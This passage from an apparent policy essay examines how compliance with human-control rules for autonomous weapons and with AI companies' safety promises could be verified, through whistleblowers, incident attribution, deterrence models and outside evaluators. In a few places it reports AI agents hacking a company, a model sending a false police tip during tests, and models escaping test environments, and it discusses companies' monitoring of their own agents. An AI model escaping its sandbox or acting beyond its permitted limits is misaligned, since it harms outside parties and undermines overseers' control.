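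Pasechnik told British intelligence, and Britain and the United States first raised the matter with Moscow privately. Vanunu's account, by contrast, appeared in a newspaper. This gave governments shared evidence, which makes a joint response easier.

A warning may achieve nothing even if it reaches the right people. In the 1970s the Dutch technician Frits Veerman warned that his colleague Abdul Qadeer Khan was stealing uranium-enrichment secrets for Pakistan. Nobody listened, Veerman lost his job, and Pakistan later developed a nuclear bomb. The Dutch authority for whistleblowers did not acknowledge what he had done until 2020.

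### What fraud and cartels suggest

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 19 per cent of them, more than any other group. Industry regulators revealed 16 per cent, auditors and the media 14 per cent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, only 6 per cent. According to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010), a later version of the study found that employees revealed 17 per cent of 216 frauds.

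These are shares of the frauds that were discovered, not the chance that an employee reveals a fraud. If only a third of all frauds were discovered, employees would have revealed about 6 per cent of the total, measured over the whole life of each fraud rather than per year.

Research on cartels comes closer to a yearly rate. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that the American authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance per year of catching a price-fixing cartel. They too had to work from cartels that were eventually caught, and their estimate covers every means of detection, not just insiders. Even if the chance was as high as 17 per cent, it did not stop those firms from forming cartels, presumably because the profits were large or the penalties mild.

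Dyck and colleagues also found that money helps explain why employees speak up, whereas reputation usually gives people little incentive to expose fraud. People who report fraud against the US government can receive part of the money it recovers. These rewards affected detection without producing more frivolous suits. When a state secretly automates its drones, there is no stolen money to recover and share, so someone else would have to fund the reward.

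### A citizen's duty to report

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, proposed in *Societal Verification* (1993) that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member to pass laws giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. He thought catching 90 to 95 per cent of violations was good enough for most weapons but not for nuclear ones, since a state could blackmail the others with a few hidden bombs.

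The idea dates from the 1950s, and some earlier versions were more generous to informants. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. Leo Szilard suggested that the accused government pay the informant a million dollars tax-free, and get the money back if the information proved false. Rotblat feared that rewards might encourage false reports. The fraud study gives some reason to worry less about this, although courts screen fraud suits and would not screen reports of secret weapons.

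Rotblat cited a 1958 poll in which at least half the respondents in each of six countries said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Across the whole survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. This is encouraging because scientists and engineers are the most likely witnesses, but telling a pollster this carries none of the risk of actually reporting, and all six countries were democracies.

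He also wanted scientific associations to notice when specialists changed jobs or stopped publishing. That would help less with human-control rules, because ordinary programmers, not just a handful of known experts, can remove an approval step. Phones and social media have since made reporting easier, but Bansak (2012) still found it hard to be "completely sanguine" about the idea.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. Three rely on personnel, for instance through whistleblower programmes, and the other three rely on chips or on devices attached to chips.

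Inspectors could also interview staff, which might draw information from people who would never volunteer it. Interviewing everybody on a team privately would make it harder for the security service to tell who had talked. If five people knew of a breach and each had a 5 per cent chance of revealing it when asked, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of them would.

Iraq is a discouraging precedent for relying on insiders. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. The first scientists the inspectors approached refused to speak without an Iraqi official in the room, and the inspectors took nobody abroad before the war began. These refusals, like Iraq's earlier obstruction of inspectors, made Iraq look guilty even though it had disarmed.

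### Legal protection for AI staff in late 2026

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector staff generally cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal acts. A company that quietly drops a voluntary promise to require human approval may not be breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may not be protected.

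California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap for developers of the most powerful models. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* distinguishes two kinds of report:

- Any employee may report a violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. Large developers have to follow the safety framework that they publish. If a framework promises human approval and the company secretly switches it off, an employee can report that.
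- Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain dangers count, such as a model that evades its developer's control.

Companies may not use contracts or internal policies to prevent these disclosures, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and allows an employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit to recover legal fees.

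SB 53 has large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from its protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although companies often use contractors to test models for dangers. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, a small sum for one with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages. The law also doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public. It protects employees who report to managers, the state attorney general or a federal authority, so a rival company would learn of the breach only if an official acted on the report openly.

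Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups still listed whistleblower protection among the measures Congress should consider. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft that month would have overridden state AI laws. A federal law could therefore also weaken what California has enacted.

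Legal protection matters less if staff do not trust it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating how the company's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. The researchers said the company had punished them for speaking out or working with outsiders, and that the firings were having a chilling effect. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Most of their former colleagues cannot check who is right, and anyone who thinks retaliation is possible has a reason to keep quiet.

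The firings did not silence everyone. In November, more than two dozen sources described the dangers of unreleased models to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. But voicing a general fear is easier than documenting a particular breach. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by whistleblower advocates, OpenAI kept at least one incident involving its agents quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Some employees presumably knew about it during those weeks.

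### Classified work

Most breaches by a state would happen inside classified programmes, where these laws help very little. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Other American laws let military and intelligence staff take classified concerns to an inspector general or to Congress, but not to a newspaper. Disclosing them to a foreign rival is a serious crime.

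An official who follows the rules reports a breach only to the government that made the promise. Congress might then force the armed forces to restore human control, which would help compliance even if the rival never heard of the breach. But if the promise was non-binding, like the Lima statement, automating the decision might be legal, in which case a law that protects reports of illegality would not apply. Rotblat's treaty clause would make it lawful to tell international inspectors, but governments that refuse to show inspectors their source code would probably be reluctant to accept it.

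### False reports and harsh states

An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States presented his account to the Security Council in February 2003, and he later admitted that he had made it up. A rival could also plant a false witness. Rotblat worried that a government planning a violation might flood the system with hoaxes to discredit it, and suggested ignoring anonymous reports and punishing deliberate lies. Informants in danger have good reason to want anonymity, so an inspectorate could take their names but keep them secret.

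The damage from false reports depends on how common they are. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is cheating, that a real breach produces a report in 39 per cent of years, and that false reports appear in 5 per cent of honest years. A report then raises A's estimate to about 29 per cent. With the payoffs used earlier for responses to a suspected breach, that justifies a reversible response but not a permanent one. If A counts only reports with documents that are hard to forge, it might get them in 10 per cent of years with a breach and 0.1 per cent of honest years. One such report would raise A's estimate from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent.

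Harsh states are a more serious problem, because q may be as low there as it was at Biopreparat. If a democracy and a dictatorship signed the same rule, the risk of insiders reporting a breach might deter the democracy but hardly affect the dictatorship. This is close to Ford's fear that such rules bind only scrupulous governments. Rotblat replied that an international office inside each country would make reporting easier, and that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. That seems optimistic for a country whose police could watch who enters the office.

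An open state gets something in return, because its rivals can learn from the absence of disclosures. If they start with a 5 per cent suspicion that it has been cheating, ten years without a report from 50 independent insiders should reduce that suspicion to less than 0.1 per cent. If half of all programmes never leak, the suspicion falls only to about 2.6 per cent. Strong whistleblower protection could therefore help an honest government reassure its rivals, provided they believe its staff are free to talk.

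### Fewer witnesses

Rotblat expected insiders to be especially good at exposing nuclear weapons because building them takes many specialists and complex facilities. Software needs far fewer people. If q, each person's yearly chance of disclosing a breach, is 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance that someone discloses it is about 86 per cent in a targeting cell of 2,000 people, but only 2 per cent among the 20 who can do the same work with Maven. AI agents that write and test code could reduce the number of people further, and at an AI company a single administrator might be able to switch off an approval step.

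A breach creates more witnesses once it becomes routine. Drone operators stop receiving requests, instructors lose students and suppliers lose orders for jam-resistant radios. An autonomous mode that a state keeps in reserve for the first day of a war has none of these effects and leaves no wreckage to examine.

States could agree to have separate teams write, test and install weapons software, and to move staff between them regularly, so that many people would be able to expose a breach. But these people would also know other things about the weapon, such as how to jam it, and a foreign intelligence service might pay them for that information instead.

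## Whether harm by autonomous systems can be traced to a decision

If no insider reports a breach, rivals may learn of it only when a weapon harms somebody. The victim then has to find out whose weapon it was, whether anybody ordered the attack, and whether the owner had handed the decision to a machine. Doubt about any of these can protect a party that broke a human-control rule or lead others to blame one that kept it.

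| What the victim needs to know | What a guilty party can say | Why an innocent party may take the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whose weapon was it? | Somebody else launched it | Another party copied its drones, or jamming sent one off course |
| Did anybody order the attack? | The weapon malfunctioned | A real malfunction looks deliberate |
| Had a machine taken over the decision? | An operator approved the attack | The operator's approval left no record, or only a secret one |

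A state's excuses for harm by an autonomous weapon are hard to combine. If it blames a malfunction, it admits that the weapon was its own and invites the question of why nobody stopped it. If it wants to hide an autonomous mode, it is better off blaming an operator, because a human mistake suggests that a human was in charge.

### Incidents with a disputed author or cause

A state can deny an attack even when few people believe the denial. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) recounts how Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence. The Houthis, a Yemeni group allied with Iran, claimed responsibility. Such a denial gives sympathetic governments, and sometimes the victim, a reason not to act.

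Innocence can be just as hard to establish as guilt. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Early reports blamed Russia. A day later, Poland and NATO said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile, which Ukraine denied.

When a drone crosses a border near Russia, it is often unclear whose decision sent it there. On 1 September 2026, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its territory while Ukraine was attacking western Russia, and one crossed the border (Myronyshena, 2026, *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia, whose military sent up an interceptor drone but did not identify the first drone's origin (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Ukrainian military drones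 have been straying into neighbouring countries (The Jerusalem Post, *NATO jets activated following airspace threat over Latvia*), but in June Latvia blamed Russian electronic warfare for a drone in its airspace (CBS News, *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*). One country may therefore launch a drone and another determine where it ends up.

The clearest recent case of a state blaming a malfunction came on 9 March 2022, when an unarmed Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but that August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Pakistan had asked for a joint investigation but did not get one, so it had to rely on India's word for both the first explanation and the revised one.

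Doubt can remain even after investigators have examined the wreckage, as it did with the drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that investigators found no antenna, so nobody could have steered the drone at the end. Russian forces had sent it to the petrol station, where its software picked out propane tanks, but it missed them and hit a wall near people who were sheltering. Russia could say that a person chose the petrol station and that the deaths were an accident. Whether this would breach a human-control rule depends on whether the rule lets a person choose a place or requires them to choose the object that the weapon hits. Investigators could at least read this drone's software, which never happened in the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya.

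### What one incident proves

Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has broken the rule, and then a drone hits an ambulance. Incidents of this kind happen in 20 per cent of years if B has broken the rule and in 5 per cent if B complies.

Out of 1,000 rivals like B, about 100 would have broken the rule, and 20 of those would have an incident that year. Of the 900 that comply, 45 would have one. So 20 of the 65 rivals with an incident would have broken the rule, and the chance that B has broken it is now about 31 per cent.

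Whether A should retaliate on that basis depends on whether it can reverse its response. With the payoffs used earlier for a suspected breach, a reversible response makes sense if the probability of a breach is above about 2 per cent, and a permanent one only if it is above 46 per cent. A could reasonably impose sanctions or allow limited autonomous attacks for a few weeks, but it should not give up human control permanently. If it retaliated after every such incident, it would punish a compliant state about 69 per cent of the time.

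A second incident would raise A's estimate of the chance of a breach to 64 per cent if the two incidents were independent. But one undiscovered fault can cause several accidents. If a compliant state that has had one accident has a 15 per cent chance of another, the second incident raises the estimate only to 37 per cent. Doubt about who owned the weapon also lowers the estimate. If A is only 60 per cent sure after a single incident that the drone was B's, it should put the chance of a breach at about 22 per cent instead of 31.

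The result also depends heavily on how often compliant states have accidents:

| Yearly chance of an incident if B complies | Chance of a breach after one incident |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 15% | 13% |

A state knows much better than its rivals how often its own autonomous weapons fail. A state that plans to break the human-control rule therefore benefits from a reputation for carelessness, because its rivals will attribute more incidents to accidents. An honest state could publish how often its weapons fail, but that would also help an enemy who wanted to make them fail.

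A's suspicion before an incident matters as much as the incident itself. In February 2024 a German warship fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea, and both missed. The allies investigated it as an accident (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). If a government starts with a suspicion of 0.1 per cent, evidence as strong as in the example raises it only to 0.4 per cent. Rivals start with much more suspicion, so they are less likely to believe the same excuse.

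### When there are several suspects

The example so far has one suspect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender that faces several, with cyberattacks in mind. The game works as follows:

1. At most one of the potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack. It knows what it would gain, and attacks if this exceeds the added risk of retaliation, which would cost it 1.
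2. The defender sees a signal. The signal may point to the right attacker or the wrong one, miss an attack altogether, or report one that never happened.
3. The defender estimates how likely each suspect is to be guilty, using both the signal and how often it expects each of them to attack.
4. Retaliation is worth y to the defender, but it loses 1 if the target is innocent. So it retaliates against a suspect only if the chance of guilt is above 1 − y.

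At 31 per cent, the defender would retaliate only if y were above 0.69, meaning that it valued punishing the guilty highly compared with avoiding a mistake.

Officials have mistaken a deliberate cyberattack for a malfunction and blamed another attack on the wrong country. When the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking Iran's uranium centrifuges, Iranian officials suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

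The main result is that when one party becomes more aggressive, the others become more willing to attack. Suppose a signal that points to C follows 60 per cent of C's attacks but also 20 per cent of B's, and that each of them uses one in five of its opportunities to attack. After this signal, A is 75 per cent sure that C is guilty. If B becomes more aggressive and uses three in five, the same signal makes A only 50 per cent sure. If A needs to be 60 per cent sure, it no longer retaliates against C, even though neither C nor A's intelligence has changed. C can then attack with less risk of retaliation, and its extra attacks in turn weaken the evidence against B.

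This process eventually stops, because suspicion depends on how often the parties attack relative to one another. If B and C both doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before. But a defender that concentrates on its most aggressive rival makes it easier for everyone else to attack without being blamed. Some attackers also imitate that rival. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate a party that is aggressive and easy to recognise, so a country whose drones have a distinctive design might attract imitators.

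### How better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an example with invented numbers in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks. Then it learns to detect them all, but the newly detected attacks appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

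| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Certainty of guilt when the signal points to Israel** | 76% | 67% |
| **Certainty of guilt when the signal points to Saudi Arabia** | 100% | 50% |
| **How often Israel attacks when it can** | 80% | 100% |
| **How often Saudi Arabia attacks when it can** | 50% | 100% |

Iran stops retaliating for attacks that appear to be Saudi once they might be Israeli. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes signals that point to Israel less reliable too. Iran ends up never retaliating, even though it misses fewer attacks than before.

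Better evidence can also lead to more attacks when there is only one suspect. In another example, an alarm sounds after 75 per cent of attacks, and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The attacker strikes at a quarter of its opportunities. The defender then becomes able to find conclusive proof after a quarter of attacks, all of which would otherwise have produced only an alarm. An alarm without proof is now more likely to be false, so the defender retaliates for it less often, and the attacker strikes at a third of its opportunities.

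Something similar could happen with wreckage. If investigators learned to recover targeting software from some drones, a wreck without it would count as stronger evidence of compliance than it does today. That would help states that had kept the rule, but also those whose drones erased their software in time. Other improvements, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without making them harder to attribute, always strengthen deterrence in the model.

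Reversible responses also have a drawback in the model. Adding a punishment that hurts attackers at least as much as the existing one always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it and attackers can count on that. Sanctions suit weak evidence, but a defender may use them in place of a harsher response that would have deterred the attack.

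A defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliate more readily after some signals than it would want to at the time, and in some cases less readily after ambiguous ones. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019), by the same researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation for clearly attributable attacks and restraint for the rest. Baliga explained in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that without such restraint, others could exploit the policy by letting someone else be blamed for their attacks.

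Secretly breaking a human-control rule differs from the attacks in the model. The model's attacker wants the attack to happen, but a state that secretly automates its drones wants them to fight better and may be surprised when one hits an ambulance. It may not even know whether its software failed or did what its engineers had trained it to do. A false alarm in the model also involves no actual attack, whereas a drone accident leaves real victims, and their government will find it harder to do nothing.

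There are usually fewer suspects, too. A drone that hits a Ukrainian trench is almost certainly Russian, so one suspect's boldness cannot encourage another's. Drones also leave debris and radar tracks. But *Attribution and Operational Art* (2018) argues that states can conceal their role in attacks in every kind of warfare, including through covert drone strikes. The model therefore fits stray drones on NATO's border, or attacks by armed groups with several possible sponsors, much better than it fits an open war between two armies.

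### Whether people forgive a machine's mistake

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, found that American national security experts were more inclined to think an accident deserved retaliation if the rival's weapon that killed American troops used AI than if only human operators were involved. This gives a government whose AI weapon causes such an accident another reason to blame a human operator instead of the software, whether or not there was an operator.

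The experts were also less willing to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. A government that used software to identify an attacker might therefore hesitate to act on the result.

Erik Lin-Greenberg's research suggests that destroying a drone tends to provoke less aggressive retaliation than destroying a crewed aircraft, according to The Forge, an Australian defence publication.

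In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 experts in 48 teams advise the American president during an invented crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new American AI weapon. Telling them that the weapon was less accurate, or that its crew had less training, had no measurable effect on their recommendations. The weapon then misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. The teams' response depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect of accuracy or training. It also cannot show whether Chinese leaders would have believed that the deaths were accidental.

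Sukin and Hedgecock tested deniability more directly on 735 cadets at West Point. Each read about an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight civilians. The researchers varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether the attacker was Iran's army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. Escalation included answering a cyberattack with an armed attack, or striking a group's sponsor instead of the group. About 41 per cent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack and 5 per cent after an armed attack.

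The answer choices offered to the cadets explain part of this difference, since a cadet who reads about an armed attack by Iran's army has few ways left to escalate. The researchers checked this by comparing the cadets' answers with random choice. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected if the cadets had chosen at random.

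Deniability still protected the sponsor from the harshest response. Among cadets told that Iran's army had attacked, 27 per cent wanted an armed strike on Iran, compared with only 7 per cent of those told that the attackers were insurgents with known Iranian ties. Most of the second group preferred to strike the insurgents, although 71 per cent thought the ties to Iran were strong. A state that blames its own software has no such group for others to retaliate against instead, which may be another reason why the excuse is a poor one.

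### Making states liable whatever the cause

The philosopher Peter Asaro warned that states might blame malfunctioning systems instead of taking responsibility for their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute. One remedy is strict liability, which would hold a state liable for all the harm its weapons cause, even if they malfunctioned.

A 1972 treaty already makes states liable for damage their satellites cause on the ground, without proof of negligence. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the treaty, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

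For weapons, the victim would still have to identify the owner, but it would no longer matter whether the attack was deliberate. Suppose B pays a penalty P for every incident. In the earlier example, a breach raises the yearly chance of an incident from 5 to 20 per cent, so it adds 0.15P to B's expected penalties. With g = 0.5, a P of about 3.3 deters the breach. If victims can identify the owner only half the time, P has to be about 6.7. In either case, a state that complied would pay about 0.17 a year on average for accidents not caused by a breach.

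Penalising compliant states for accidents is tolerable if the penalty is money. The victim receives what the owner pays, and two states with equally reliable weapons would roughly break even over time. If the penalty is military retaliation, both sides can lose. Two compliant states that each have a 5 per cent yearly chance of an incident have, between them, a 64 per cent chance of at least one in ten years. If they had promised to retaliate whatever the cause, they would probably fight within a decade even though neither had broken the rule. A third party could also stage an incident to set them against each other, and the accused state could not avoid retaliation by proving a malfunction.

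If Russian jamming sends a Ukrainian drone into Latvia, strict liability makes Ukraine pay for damage that Russia caused. An exception for enemy interference would be fairer, but any state could then claim that an enemy had jammed its drone.

Strict liability also penalises harm, not the breach. If automation reduced B's yearly chance of an incident from 5 to 3 per cent, B would pay less on average after breaking the rule than before. If B kept an autonomous mode in reserve for a war, it would incur no liability for that mode until the war began.

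States could deal with part of this problem by separating compensation from punishment. The system's owner would always pay for the damage, but would face heavier sanctions only if it could not show that a person had chosen the target. The sealed recordings that Gubrud and Altmann proposed could provide that evidence. Rivals have compensated each other for mistaken attacks before, though slowly. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

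## Whether rival AI companies keep promises that outsiders cannot check

Unlike a state at war, an AI company can be sued and can lose customers or staff to a competitor, which gives it reasons to keep its promises. But many of these promises concern work that happens entirely inside the company's own computers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that company policies share, including a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. Outsiders may never learn that the capability appeared.

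Anthropic and OpenAI made more specific promises in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law and announced steps the company would take without one. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

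| Promise | Who could see a breach |
|---|---|
| No general release for now | Everybody |
| Six-week training delay | Staff and evaluators inside the company |
| 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | Staff who use the model, and evaluators who can read its logs |
| Review before staff use | The reviewers and the staff |
| Halt order within 35 seconds | Engineers, and evaluators if they can test it |

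### Who could tell if Anthropic skipped the wait

Competitors could not tell from a finished model whether its predecessor had started helping to build it a week early. Anthropic also decides for itself when training has ended and which models advance the frontier. Much research makes a model both safer and more capable, so a manager could classify a project as safety research and sincerely believe that the company was keeping its promise.

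The best-placed outsiders are evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

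Suppose staff send the new model a million requests during the wait, and 10,000 of them serve forbidden research. An evaluator who read 300 requests at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one forbidden request. If only 100 were forbidden, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Those 100 could still produce a lot of research, because a single request can set an AI agent to work for days. The check also fails if the logs are incomplete or the evaluator cannot tell what a request is for.

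The temptation to skip a wait is probably small so far. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that 14-day waits by Anthropic throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks. Skipping one wait would save less time than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless.

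Amodei wants the law to require waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's conduct over 14 days would be weak evidence of what it would do over 90 days.

### How companies differ from rival states

People move between AI companies far more easily than officers move between hostile armies, and they remember what their last employer did. Amodei relies on this in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may name a practice only to fit in. Recruits and customers, like a state's treaty partners, cannot punish a breach they never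 hear of.

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and a listed company can also face lawsuits and regulatory action if it misleads investors about something important. Careful wording reduces that risk. For example, Amodei announced the 14-day wait "as an experiment", so Anthropic could end it without having said anything false.

A company can also change its rules openly, and if it can rewrite a burdensome promise within weeks, it has little need to break it in secret. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its main safety commitments, as voluntary. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Anthropic publishes each version with the changes marked, so competitors can see what it has dropped.

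Companies fear later consequences less when competition is fast. If a company thinks there is an even chance each year that somebody will win the race for good, its yearly discount factor, δ, is at most 0.5. With a temptation of g = 0.5, deterring a breach takes a 50 per cent chance of detection per year at δ = 0.5, compared with 5.6 per cent at δ = 0.9. Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

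A hidden breach can also free up a lot of computing power. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models takes about a fifth of the computing power in a cluster, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Switching it off would leave 25 per cent more for the cluster's other work. OpenAI has a selfish reason to keep the monitoring on, since it would suffer if its agents escaped control, but a company in a hurry might risk switching it off for a few weeks.

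### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had already tested how much an outsider can learn. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team examined internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

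METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The public evidence is much less precise. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". This reason is plausible, because a competitor could use such data. Armies face a similar problem with inspectors, since the access needed to check compliance can also expose secrets to a rival.

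The assessment still revealed information that the public could not have found. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

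The public sentence was probably true but misleading, because a reader could take "not yet" to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's review caused the change.

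In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had mistakenly counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and crude to show much about the risk. It also thought the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, though METR accepted that conclusion on other grounds.

The terms of these reviews affect how much a reader should trust them. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto publication and remove any passage. It removed nothing, but readers would not have seen a review it vetoed. For the November assessment, METR was allowed to tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them.

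METR can also tell each AI company whether its competitors comply without passing on their secrets, because it is a neutral evaluator that visits all of them. No inspectorate does this for military software. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The arrangement depends on the companies continuing to invite METR in, which may be why Amodei wants the law to require it.

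### Incidents that come to light late

A company may not know about a failure in its own systems for months. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described how Claude had acted on real websites, some run by government agencies, during tests and internal work. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

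Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also got out of their test environments over the summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

The tip was an accident, and Anthropic was not hiding a broken promise. But the incident shows that a company's statement that its models stayed within their limits is only as reliable as its monitoring. A company that monitors poorly will have less to disclose and may look safer than one that monitors well.

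### What the law adds

State laws turn some of these promises into duties:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Follow the safety framework they publish, and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

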